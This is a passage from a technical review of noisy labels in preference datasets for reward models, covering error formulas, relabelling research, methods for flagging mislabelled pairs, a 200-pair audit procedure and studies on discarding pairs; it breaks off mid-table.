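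It also assumes that the flagged pairs cover the same mix of subjects as the others. If a filter flags nearly all the medical pairs, discarding them leaves the model with almost no medical comparisons, which is much worse than losing a fifth of an evenly mixed dataset. If 80% of the flagged pairs are wrong, keeping them would be even worse, because there would be few correct medical labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

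The score differences must be small, too. Without that approximation, the value of a noisy label relative to an error-free one is

(1 − 2e)² × s(1 − s) / [q(1 − q)],

where s is σ(Δ) and q = e + (1 − 2e)s is the probability after errors. At a noise rate of 25%, this is 25% for a near-tie but only 12% for a pair with a true difference of 2. Random errors are more damaging on clear pairs, where an error-free annotator would seldom have chosen the worse response. The formula therefore understates how much a team gains by removing or correcting labels that are plainly wrong.

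A label can go against the majority without being an error as the formula defines it. If 60% of careful annotators prefer A, the other 40% are answering honestly, and the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for their disagreement. A team that counts their labels as wrong will overestimate its noise rate. When annotators differ in taste, there may be no single Δ that applies to all of them, in which case effective pairs are the wrong unit.

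### Older research on repeated labelling

Researchers in machine learning faced a similar choice when they began buying labels from online crowds. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, separated the cost of obtaining an unlabelled example from the cost of labelling it. If 2K + 1 people each answer correctly with probability p, their majority is right with probability

Σ C(2K + 1, i) p^(2K + 1 − i) (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to K,

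where i is the number of wrong votes. Three people who are each right 70% of the time reach about 78% together. At 90%, going from three people to eleven adds very little.

In experiments with decision trees trained on 12 datasets with simulated errors, repeated labelling sometimes helped even when new examples were free. When examples had a cost, labelling everything several times could be much better than labelling it once. Choosing which examples to relabel was generally better still.

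Labelling every preference pair three times is hard to justify on these terms. At a noise rate of 25%, a pair with one label is worth 0.25 effective pairs, and a pair labelled by a majority of three is worth 0.47. The two extra judgements are worthwhile only if obtaining the prompt and responses costs more than about 1.25 times as much as one judgement, and it usually costs far less. For pairs that cannot be replaced, however, repeated labelling may be the only way to get more information from them.

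A filter strengthens the case for relabelling because the money goes to pairs that are more likely to be mislabelled. In the worked example, relabelling 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, with a 5% error rate in the new labels, would raise the total from 2,500 effective pairs to 3,364. Relabelling the flagged pairs instead would raise it to 4,096 or 6,400, depending on the filter's precision.

In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) argue that repeated labelling helps some models more than others partly because models differ in flexibility. In their example, a model learns from people's ages who counts as a senior citizen. A model that can only draw one dividing line will put it near 65 even if some labels are wrong, but a model that can divide the ages into any number of regions will learn the mistakes as exceptions. The error bound they used again contains (1 − 2e)²,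 and it implies that the best number of labels per example rises with the model's flexibility.

Their simulations followed the same pattern. With a budget of 500 labels, each 75% likely to be correct, logistic regression and support vector machines, which drew simple boundaries, did best with one label per example. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models did better with repeated labels. Repetition helped most when workers were moderately accurate (around 65–75%), because good workers need little correction and a majority vote among a few very poor workers is still unreliable.

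Single labels worked better than repeated labels once the budget was large enough. When labels were 75% accurate, decision trees trained on repeated labels performed better until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. When labels were 55% accurate, they performed better only until about 4,000 labels. A large enough dataset contains so many correct labels that the model can learn to ignore the wrong ones.

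It is unclear whether relabelling suits a reward model. Its billions of parameters make it flexible enough to memorize errors, which favours relabelling. But it starts from a language model that already represents text well, and training for a single pass through the data leaves less opportunity to memorize individual labels. *Re-Active Learning* (2016), a later paper by the same three researchers, treats this as a choice to make for each label, weighing the value of less noise against that of a larger and more varied dataset.

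Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, made a stronger case for labelling each example once. Their method trains a model on the raw labels and estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model. It then retrains the model with each label weighted accordingly. Their error bound implies that, when the budget is fixed and examples cost nothing, one label per example is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

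OpenAI's estimated 84% just meets that threshold, but Anthropic's 75% does not. In the experiments, however, one label was best even at much lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, so an average label was right only 28% of the time. One label per image still gave the lowest error with the team's own method. With an older method of estimating reliability, results improved as labels per image rose from one to five.

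Wrong labels do more harm in preference data than in this image test, because they all support the same wrong answer, whereas wrong guesses among ten classes are spread over nine. The method also requires many labels from each annotator and a record of who gave each one. A team that has kept annotator identities may be able to recover some of the value of its noisy pairs without buying new judgements.

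### Simulations with preference data

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied the quality and quantity of preference labels. They used six language models to generate responses to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and treated existing reward models' scores as the true quality of those responses. They simulated annotators who made more mistakes when two responses had closer scores. To test each new reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 responses and measured its choice by the existing reward models' scores.

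In one test with 40,000 comparisons, researchers raised the error rate from 5% to 38% and compared the usual Bradley–Terry training with a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Bradley–Terry training was better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as errors increased. In a second test, they held annotator skill constant and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. The classifier was better at every size and improved more steadily with more data. The value of a noisy pair therefore depends partly on the training method, and a team with many doubtful labels could try changing the method before paying for repairs.

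A 38% error rate does less harm in these simulations than in the effective-pairs formula, because the mistakes fall mostly on near-ties. At the skill level used in the second test, the simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so none of them would count as errors in the formula.

Sun and colleagues also calculated how the share of correct labels depends on the responses, assuming that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. In their starting case, annotators pick the better response 67.5% of the time. Doubling either the annotators' skill or the spread in quality between responses raises this to 77.8%. A team that replaces near-ties can therefore get more accurate labels from the same annotators by generating responses that differ more in quality. The new pairs would then be worth more than the relabel-or-replace calculation assumes.

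In the experiments, reward models trained on pairs of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten often failed to improve the choice of responses at all. Two randomly drawn responses were on average about as close in score as these middle-ranked ones, so ordinary sampling probably produces many near-ties. Comparing responses to different prompts helped most when pairs were this close, because such responses tend to differ more in quality.

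Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, studied ambiguity in theory and in simulation. They measured regret, the reward lost when the model's top-scored response is not the best one. If most prompts have a clearly best response, small errors in the scores rarely change which response scores highest. Reducing the squared error of the scores by a factor of 1,000 lowers their upper bound on regret by a factor of 10 in general, and by a factor approaching 1,000 when preferences are very clear.

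For the simulation, they trained on 16,384 artificial comparisons and made between 10% and 80% of them ambiguous by resetting the probability of each preference to a random value between 40% and 60%. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous pairs. The researchers concluded that filtering out such pairs may be necessary, but they compared ambiguous datasets with clear ones of the same size and did not test removing the ambiguous pairs.

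The effective-pairs formula suggests that removal would help in their setting. If 2,000 of 10,000 otherwise clean pairs have random labels, keeping them leaves 6,400 effective pairs and discarding them leaves 8,000. But the simulation assigned nearly random labels to pairs whose true scores could be far apart. When two responses are equally good, an even split of labels correctly trains the model to score them alike, and a filter that removes all ambiguous pairs also discards that information.

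## Finding suspect pairs and measuring how often the flags are right

A filter produces a list of suspect pairs, but the list doesn't show how many of their labels are wrong. That share, the flag precision, depends on the noise rate e, the share D of wrong labels that the filter flags, and the share F of right labels that it flags by mistake:

p = eD / [eD + (1 − e)F].

Suppose a filter flags 80% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. If 25% of a dataset's labels are wrong, the filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 73%. If only 10% are wrong, precision drops to 47%, because there are fewer wrong labels to catch and more right ones to flag by mistake. A team therefore can't learn much from a published precision unless its own data has a noise rate similar to the experiment's. In most experiments, the researchers set the noise rate themselves by flipping labels at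 random.

### Negative margins under one reward model

The simplest detector is a reward model trained on the dataset itself. The team uses it to score both responses in every pair and flags the pairs in which the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one.

Training on a pair moves a model toward that pair's label, so a wrong label can end up with a positive margin. To avoid this, a team can split its data into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every pair has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. This takes five training runs. A deeper problem is that the four parts used for training contain the same kinds of mistakes as the fifth.

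Near-ties cause false flags too, since their margins are close to zero and can fall on either side. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them from mislabelled pairs by recording each pair's loss over several passes through HH-RLHF. Where the loss stayed high, the chosen response was often plainly worse. For example, when someone with a new cat asked what they needed, the chosen reply was "What do you want to know?", while the rejected one started with warmth, food and safety. Where the loss varied widely, people also found it hard to choose, as with two long answers about making pizza. But the groups were the half of the dataset with the highest average loss and the half with the most variable loss, so neither can consist only of bad pairs.

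### Votes of several reward models

A reward model's margins depend partly on chance, such as the order in which it saw the data. To reduce this effect, in January 2024 Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and averaged their margins. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average margin, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

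In one of these pairs, the question is how to study for a test, and the label marks "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of sensible advice. The ten margins average −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the gap varies in size from model to model but hardly in direction. For the running-routine pair, the ten margins stay close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.22, as expected for a near-tie.

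The researchers then sorted the validation pairs by average margin, divided them into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the human label in each group.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the label |
|---|---|
| Lowest margins | 16.4% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest margins | 95.6% |

If GPT-4 were always right, flag precision would be 84% in the group with the lowest margins and 46% in the group with margins near zero. A filter that flags every negative margin catches pairs of both kinds, so its precision would be between those figures. Flagging only strongly negative margins raises precision but misses more wrong labels. GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, and if it shared a bias with the reward models, such as a bias toward longer answers, these figures overstate the precision.

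In a second test, which did not depend on GPT-4, Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth.

| Training data | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Lowest two tenths | Worse than guessing |
| Next two tenths | About 50% |
| Remaining six tenths | Well above guessing |

The model trained on the highest tenth was not the best. Its training loss quickly fell to almost zero, and the researchers concluded that it had learned surface patterns. When they flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths and trained again, accuracy improved.

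These results are strong evidence that the lowest-margin pairs contradict the rest of the dataset, but weaker evidence that their labels are mistakes. Suppose a fifth of annotators honestly preferred short answers and the others preferred long ones. The ten models would learn the majority's preference and give the minority's pairs negative margins. A model trained only on those pairs would do worse than guessing on a validation set labelled by the same mix of people, and flipping their labels before training would raise its score.

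The study then trained reward models on the whole dataset with the suspect labels either flipped or softened (treated as only probably right). Ordinary training did best on the original validation labels until about 4,500 steps, after which its accuracy fell. The treated models' accuracy was steadier, including on labels from GPT-4 and on pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed. GPT-4 Turbo also judged that language models trained with the treated reward models responded much better to harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on requests for help. GPT-4 models therefore judged both the flags and the final result.

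### Disagreement with an AI judge or another annotator

A team can also get a second opinion from outside the dataset, for example from an AI judge. The team should show the judge each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and flag the pair only if the judge picks the rejected response both times. This prevents flags caused by the judge favoring whichever response comes first.

If the judge is wrong with probability g, independently of the original label, flag precision is

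e(1 − g) / [e(1 − g) + (1 − e)g].

| Noise rate of the labels | Judge wrong 10% of the time | Judge wrong 20% | Judge wrong 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 31% | 25% |
| 25% | 75% | 57% | 50% |

Flipping flagged labels requires, at a minimum, that more than half of the flags be right, which happens only when the judge is more accurate than the labels it checks. A judge that is right 80% of the time would be useful on a noisy crowd-sourced dataset, but on a carefully labelled one, most of its flags would be wrong.

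The formula also covers a second human annotator. If both annotators are equally accurate, each is wrong in half of their disagreements, whether their error rate is 5% or 40%, so a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. Mistakes they share produce no disagreement, so this check misses them.

When three annotators label a pair, the majority is usually right even if the vote is split. If each annotator is independently wrong 16% of the time, 40% of pairs get a two-to-one vote, but the majority is wrong on only 16% of those. A filter that flags every split vote therefore has a precision of 16%. Under these assumptions, 10,000 majority labels are equivalent to about 7,440 effective pairs. Keeping only the unanimous pairs reduces that to about 5,810, because the information lost outweighs the benefit of removing noise. Many splits also seem to reflect near-ties or differences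 in taste, in which case neither label may be wrong.

### The limit on what one label can reveal

A better model cannot remove all of this uncertainty, because people sometimes choose the response they would usually reject. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well any detector can do with one label per pair.

Imagine a detector that knows the true margin d between responses A and B, which no real detector does. Suppose also that half of all labels have been reversed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an unreversed label favours the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a reversed one favours it with probability σ(−|d|). The best the detector can do is to call a label reversed whenever it favours the worse response. It is then wrong about an unreversed label when the annotator happened to choose the worse response,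 and wrong about a reversed label when the reversal happened to undo such a choice. Both have the same probability, so the lowest possible error is

σ(−|d|) = 1 / (1 + exp|d|).

The proof assumes that half the labels are reversed, but most datasets are cleaner. The last two columns below give the flag precision of the same ideal detector at more realistic noise rates.

| True margin | Lowest possible error | Precision with 25% reversed | Precision with 10% reversed |
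|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 35% | 15% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 71% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 98% | 94% |

A comparison with a margin of 2 is fairly clear, since an error-free annotator picks the better response 88% of the time. But if just 10% of labels are reversed, most of the ideal detector's flags are wrong because they fall on honest choices of the less likely response.

Finding every reversed label is harder still. Luo and colleagues proved that it requires every margin to exceed roughly the natural logarithm of the number of pairs, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. In HH-RLHF, the ten reward models gave a margin of that size to a pair in which one response refused to reveal a singer's home address and the other supplied it. If a fixed share of pairs have margins below some constant, the chance of finding every reversal falls toward zero as the dataset grows. A team can overcome this limit only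 with more information, such as a second label on the same pair.

### From 91% precision in simulation to 50% on a language model

The same paper introduces RW-DPO, a version of DPO that gives each pair a reliability weight and flags pairs weighted below 1. In simulations, Luo and colleagues reversed 5% or 10% of labels, choosing only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the others, so 91% of its flags were correct. A competing method, PLC-DPO, flagged 99% of the reversed labels but also 15% of the others, so only 35% of its flags were correct.

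They then randomly reversed some of the labels on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated ratings, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the comparisons.

| Labels reversed | Share of reversals flagged | Share of other labels flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

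RW-DPO's flags were still right about twice as often as chance, but no more than half of them were right at any noise rate. Part of the reason is that the labels reversed in the language model experiment included near-ties as well as clear pairs. In the simulation, every reversal fell on a clear pair, where an ideal detector would be wrong at most 3% of the time.

The accuracy of the margins probably mattered more. When the simulated reversals included pairs with true margins as low as 1.5, precision was still 83%. But the simulated data came from the same kind of simple equation the method was fitting, with 10 or 50 features per comparison. A language model has to estimate the margin between two texts, and Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to those estimates distinguishing reversals much less sharply. A second pass through the data improved the margins, though the researchers also changed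 the cut-off between the two runs.

The measured precision may also be too low. The experiment treated every original UltraFeedback label as correct, so flagging an original label that was actually wrong counted as a false positive. If a tenth of the original labels were wrong and RW-DPO flagged them as often as the artificially reversed labels, its precision in the first row would be above 40% rather than 24%.

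### Judging labels with a model trained on them

Most of these detectors are circular because they use a reward model trained on the labels to decide which of those labels to trust. If annotators often preferred confident answers to correct ones, the model learns that preference and flags the pairs in which someone chose the correct answer. Discarding these pairs and retraining strengthens the model's preference for confident answers. Averaging ten models trained on the same labels does not help, because all ten have learned the same preference.

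Zhang and colleagues tried to weaken this loop with Collaborative Reward Modeling, in which two reward models select training data for each other:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, sort the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, so that both models begin with easy cases.
2. For each batch, have both models calculate the loss on every pair.
3. Train each model only on the pairs to which the *other* one gave a low loss. The experiments kept 70% or 80% of each batch.

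If one model wrongly accepts a pair, that pair must now pass the other model's check before it can reinforce the mistake. The experiment used HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped at random and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.42% |
| One model filtering its own data | 67.56% |
| One model, easy pairs first, no filtering | 71.50% |
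| Two models filtering for each other | 74.36% |

The model that filtered its own data did worse than one that kept all the data and trained on the easy pairs first. Using two models was also not enough unless they filtered data for each other. On the data without added noise, two separately trained models scored 68.79% when combined, while the two that filtered for each other scored 76.42% and 77.63% individually.

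The difference in flag precision was smaller. When the researchers flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% of the flags were right, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model and 40% for random selection. These figures depend on the extreme noise rate. The filter caught 83% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged about 11% of the correct ones. At the same rates, its precision would be 45% in a dataset where 10% of labels were wrong.

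Random flips are also the easiest errors to find, because they form no pattern a model could learn. If annotators consistently favour confident answers, both models learn to favour them, and neither will filter out the other's mistakes.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for labels that clash with those of similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses a good-or-bad rating of each response instead of comparisons. It represents every prompt and response as a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. It then matches the recorded ratings to the model's predictions, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the texts and the gap between rating and prediction. It has to match only a set fraction of the data, so it leaves out the ratings that would add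 the largest penalties. In tests with artificial errors, the best fraction to match was close to the share of ratings that were correct.

To choose that fraction, the researchers estimated each dataset's noise rate with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags suspect labels.

| Dataset | Share flagged by Cleanlab |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% |
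| HH-RLHF | 38.97% |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares estimated noise ratios, but they only count flagged samples, and nobody checked how many of the flags were right. The HH-RLHF figure is probably far too high. It covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the test classified each response on its own as chosen or rejected. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. Wang's ten reward models, which compared the two responses in each pair, flagged only 25% of the same dataset.

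SelectiveRM also assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more than wrong ones do. The paper acknowledges that systematic errors can break this assumption.

### What a small clean sample adds

Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate how many of them are wrong. Suppose 70% of the labels on some type of pair favour the more detailed response. This could happen because 70% of people prefer it and every label is accurate, or because 90% prefer it and a quarter of the labels are reversed (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70). More labels of the same kind would only make the 70% figure more precise. A few dozen careful judgements could distinguish the two cases.

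*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea, again for ratings of single responses. For each response, a small network estimates how likely a good rating is to be recorded as bad, and a bad one as good. The method uses these estimates to correct the noisy ratings, then compares the result with a clean sample amounting to 5% of the training data. It adjusts the network until similar responses have similar ratings in both sets. Finally, it trains the reward model with a loss that allows for the estimated errors.

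The researchers simulated errors at a rate that varied from response to response. On HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of rated responses, they measured R², the share of the variation in clean test ratings that the reward model predicted.

| Method | R² on HelpSteer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 |
| CleanRM with one noise rate for all responses | 0.100 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean sample | 0.286 |
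| Best earlier method with a clean sample | 0.291 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 |

Ordinary training did worse than predicting the average rating every time. Clean data did not guarantee a good result, and SelectiveRM nearly matched the best earlier method without any. Using the clean sample to estimate a separate noise rate for each response helped most. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean sample, or 3% of the training data.

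In these tests, the researchers used the dataset's original ratings as the clean ones and assumed they were correct. A real team has to label its own clean sample, and if the people who made the original mistakes do the labeling, the sample will contain the same mistakes.

### An audit of 200 flagged pairs

A team can measure flag precision directly by having people check a random sample of the flagged pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest relabelling a random 5% of the dataset to estimate its noise rate, but if a filter flags 20% of pairs, only about a fifth of that sample will be flagged. Sampling the flagged pairs separately is a more efficient way to measure precision.

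1. Fix the filter and its cut-off. Draw 200 flagged pairs at random, and another 200 from the unflagged pairs.
2. Remove the old labels and the filter's scores, mix the two sets, and randomize which response comes first. Annotators who know that a pair is suspect will expect to find a mistake.
3. Have three careful annotators judge each pair independently. Let them answer that there is no real difference or that neither response is acceptable.
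4. Compare their majority verdict with the old label, and count the labels that were wrong, right, or had no clear winner.
5. Divide the number of wrong labels by 200, counting each pair without a clear winner as half a wrong label, since its label favours either response by chance.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the result.

For the interval, the Wilson formula works well even when the share is close to 0% or 100%. With an observed share q in a sample of n pairs, the 95% interval is

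[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

In the earlier worked example, where a quarter of the labels were wrong and the filter flagged a fifth of the pairs, keeping was best below 37% precision and flipping was best above 67%. The audit would point to these choices:

| Wrong labels among 200 | Estimated precision | 95% interval | Best free option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 33–47% | Discard, though keeping could be as good |
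| 130 | 65% | 58–71% | Discard, though flipping could be as good |
| 160 | 80% | 74–85% | Flip |

An unclear result near a threshold matters little, because there the two options are worth about the same.

The annotators' mistakes bias the estimate toward 50%. If the observed precision is q and their majority verdict is wrong with probability g, the corrected precision is (q − g)/(1 − 2g). With g at 7%, an observed 80% becomes 85%, and 40% becomes 38%. The flagged pairs may be harder than average, so a team should estimate g by having a second panel judge some of the same pairs.

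The unflagged sample is used to estimate how many wrong labels the filter missed. If the filter flagged 20% of the dataset, and 130 of the 200 sampled flagged labels and 30 of the 200 sampled unflagged ones are wrong, the overall noise rate is about 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 15% = 25%. Flagged labels account for 13 of those 25 percentage points, so the filter found about half of the wrong labels.

Precision can differ greatly within the flagged group, as the GPT-4 comparison on HH-RLHF suggests. A team could check 100 pairs with strongly negative margins and 100 with mildly negative ones, which would estimate precision for each group to within about nine percentage points. It could then flip the strongly negative pairs and discard or keep the mildly negative ones. Sampling subjects such as medicine and coding separately would show whether the filter works equally well across them.

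A cheaper test, which needs no annotators, is to flip some labels deliberately and count how many the filter finds. But this measures how well the filter detects random errors, and a filter that finds most of those may still miss the mistakes that annotators make consistently.

The full audit takes 1,200 judgements, which cost $840 at $0.70 each or $24,000 at the expert rate of $20. A team with expert data could instead have one specialist judge only the audit's 200 flagged pairs, for $4,000, and accept a less certain answer. Replacing all 2,000 flagged pairs would cost $50,000.

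## Discarding pairs: measured gains and what is lost

Discarding flagged pairs needs no reviewers and no change to the training method. In several experiments, models trained on a filtered dataset did better than models trained on the full one. But most of these experiments used cheap AI labels, and few compared discarding with repairing the same pairs.

### Smaller datasets that beat larger ones

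Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, discarded nine tenths of UltraFeedback. Their method, BeeS, combines two margins for each pair. One comes from a public reward model. The other comes from a small language model that they trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each margin into a probability that the label is right, p₁ and p₂, and combine the two as

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

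Two probabilities of 90% combine to 98.8%, but 90% and 10% combine to 50%. A pair therefore ranks near the top only if neither model gives its label a low probability.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs with medium influence instead of those with the highest. A pair's influence is an estimate of how much a training step on it would lower the loss on a separate validation set. They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. The lowest third made the model worse on test pairs. The highest third lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, while the middle third lowered it steadily. Calculating influence took about ten hours even for a one-billion-parameter model, so for larger models they used two quicker scores and kept the pairs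 in the middle range of both.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that removes pairs whose chosen response is poor, rather than pairs with wrong labels. DPO makes the chosen response more likely even when it is mediocre, which leaves less probability for better answers. Before each pass through the data, the model being trained answers every prompt. If a reward model scores that answer above the chosen response, the method drops the pair.

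*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest filter, dropping every pair whose rejected response scored higher under an independent reward model. With five public datasets and two language models, this raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten combinations.

| Study | Data and source of labels | Share kept | Model | Full set | Random subset | Filtered set |
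|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng | UltraFeedback, AI | 10% | Llama-3-8B | 17.3 | 12.3 | 19.5 |
| Deng | Reddit summaries, human | 2,000 pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | 36.8 | 46.5 | 83.3 |
| Deng | HH-RLHF, human | 2,000 pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.0 | 84.3 | 90.3 |
| Zhang | UltraFeedback, AI | 64% | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 74.8 | 84.0 |
| Zhang | UltraFeedback, AI | 64% | Qwen3-8B | 61.4 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
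| Morimura | HH-RLHF helpfulness prompts, AI | Falls with each pass | Pythia-2.8B | 54.3 | – | 62.8 |
| Djuhera | UltraFeedback, AI | About 75% | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4 | – | 52.9 |
| Djuhera | HelpSteer, human | 70–80% | Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.0 | – | 58.6 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Djuhera's are benchmark averages, and the others are win rates decided by an AI judge.

The random subsets help separate the benefit of choosing good pairs from the effect of training on fewer pairs. On the Reddit summaries, 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset by ten points, so something besides the choice of pairs must have hurt training on the full set. BeeS still beat the random subset by 37 points. On HH-RLHF, BeeS did not beat the full set, and the 1.75-point gap is within sampling error for 400 test prompts. Most of HH-RLHF was redundant for that test, but there is no sign that it was harmful.

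In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to keep clear pairs. Starting from the Bradley–Terry model, they show that the loss measured on a sample of labels is closer to its expected value when score differences are large and consistent. In tests on three open models, filtering on this basis gave reward models higher "calibrated accuracy" and improved the language models trained with them.

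### The dispute over hard pairs

Researchers disagree about whether to discard difficult pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that training on difficult UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, kept only the most challenging 5% of HH-RLHF and obtained better results overall than with the full set.

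Much of the conflict comes from what each team calls hard.

| Study | Pairs that count as hard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | High loss on held-out data | Harmful |
| Deng | Margin near zero | Somewhat worse than random pairs |
| Deng | Both responses fit the prompt about equally well | Better than random on HH-RLHF (90.0 against 84.3), worse on summaries (41.3 against 46.5) |
| Deng | Strongly negative margin | Far worse than random pairs |
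| Zhu | The model gives low probability to words typical of chosen responses | Better than the full set on most measures |

A loss above 0.69 means the margin is negative, so ranking pairs by loss puts mislabelled pairs near the top along with difficult ones. Deng and colleagues found that models learned strongly negative pairs as quickly as strongly positive ones, even though the negative pairs contradicted the rest of the data. On UltraFeedback, models trained on random pairs had a win rate of 83%, compared with 73–77% for pairs with margins near zero and 26–37% for pairs with strongly negative margins.

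The noise rate matters for the same reason. A pair that the model gets wrong is more likely to be mislabelled in a noisy dataset than in a carefully labelled one, where the label is often correct and the model can learn from it.

Even with error-free labels, some close pairs are informative and others are not. Suppose two responses differ only in accuracy, by an amount d, and the model has to learn the weight w that people give to accuracy. The margin is then wd. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one label carries about w is

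d² × σ(wd) × [1 − σ(wd)].

With w = 1, this comes to 0.01 at a margin of 0.2, 0.44 at a margin of 2.4, and 0.09 at a margin of 6. The label is almost random when the responses barely differ and predictable when they differ enormously. The most informative margin is about 2.4, where 92% of people prefer the better response.

If one response is more accurate and the other is shorter, the two advantages can cancel out and leave a margin of zero. The label is still evidence of how people trade accuracy against brevity. With an accuracy gap of 2.4 and a known weight on brevity, it provides 2.4² × 1/4 = 1.44 units of information about the weight on accuracy, over three times the maximum for a pair that differs in accuracy alone. A filter that discards small margins removes these pairs along with pairs of nearly identical responses.

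Margin can also be confused with the quality of the chosen response. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and built pairs from set points in the score distribution. Some of the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are below, with positions given in standard deviations from the average response.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap | Win rate |
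|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | 1 | 34.6% |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 38.8% |
| +2 | 0 | 2 | 47.8% |
| +2 | −2 | 4 | 48.2% |
| Highest of 200 | Lowest of 200 | Widest | 43.1% |

Two of these sets have the same gap but differ by nine points, because one has much better chosen responses. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 added almost nothing, and the set with the widest gap did worse. If a study compares small-margin pairs with large-margin pairs without matching the quality of the chosen responses, part of the effect it attributes to the margin may therefore come from better answers.

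The value of a pair also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that their method selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within a model family than between families. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores helped Llama-3.1-8B, but on one test it lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate from 62% to 52%. This dependence has limits, since Deng's team chose pairs with a small Llama model and a separate reward model, and the same kind of selection also improved Mistral and Qwen models. A plainly wrong label is probably bad for every model, but the value of a subtle distinction may depend on whether the model can learn it and whether it already has.

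The training method differs between studies too. DEFT adds a term to the loss that rewards words typical of chosen responses, so its gains do not come from the choice of pairs alone. On a version of HH-RLHF with an extra ChatGPT answer for each prompt, DEFT raised the helpfulness score from 69.3 to 73.1, but the harmlessness score fell from 74.2 to 71.5. This tradeoff matters to a team that needs both and is considering discarding 95% of its data.

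### Losing coverage of some tasks

Djuhera and colleagues measured how filtering changed the mix of tasks. They wanted to improve on TuluDPO, the best of their five datasets, which has about 270,000 pairs. Their first recipe drew on all five datasets and kept pairs with a good prompt and a high-scoring chosen response that outscored the rejected one. The resulting dataset, UltraMix-170k, has 170,000 pairs.

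Reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% of TuluDPO to 5.8% of the new set, or from about 51,000 pairs to 10,000. Requests for information fell from 48.6% to 28.5%, according to the paper's table of task shares. Elsewhere the paper gives TuluDPO's share as 38%, which would make the drop about 10 percentage points instead of 20.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose slightly, from 53.96 with TuluDPO to 54.16, even though scores for following instructions and writing code fell. The rise came mostly from a large gain on a test of truthfulness.

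The researchers then restored 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs that the recipe had excluded, along with 3,000 information and reasoning pairs whose prompts were of only average quality.

| Training set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
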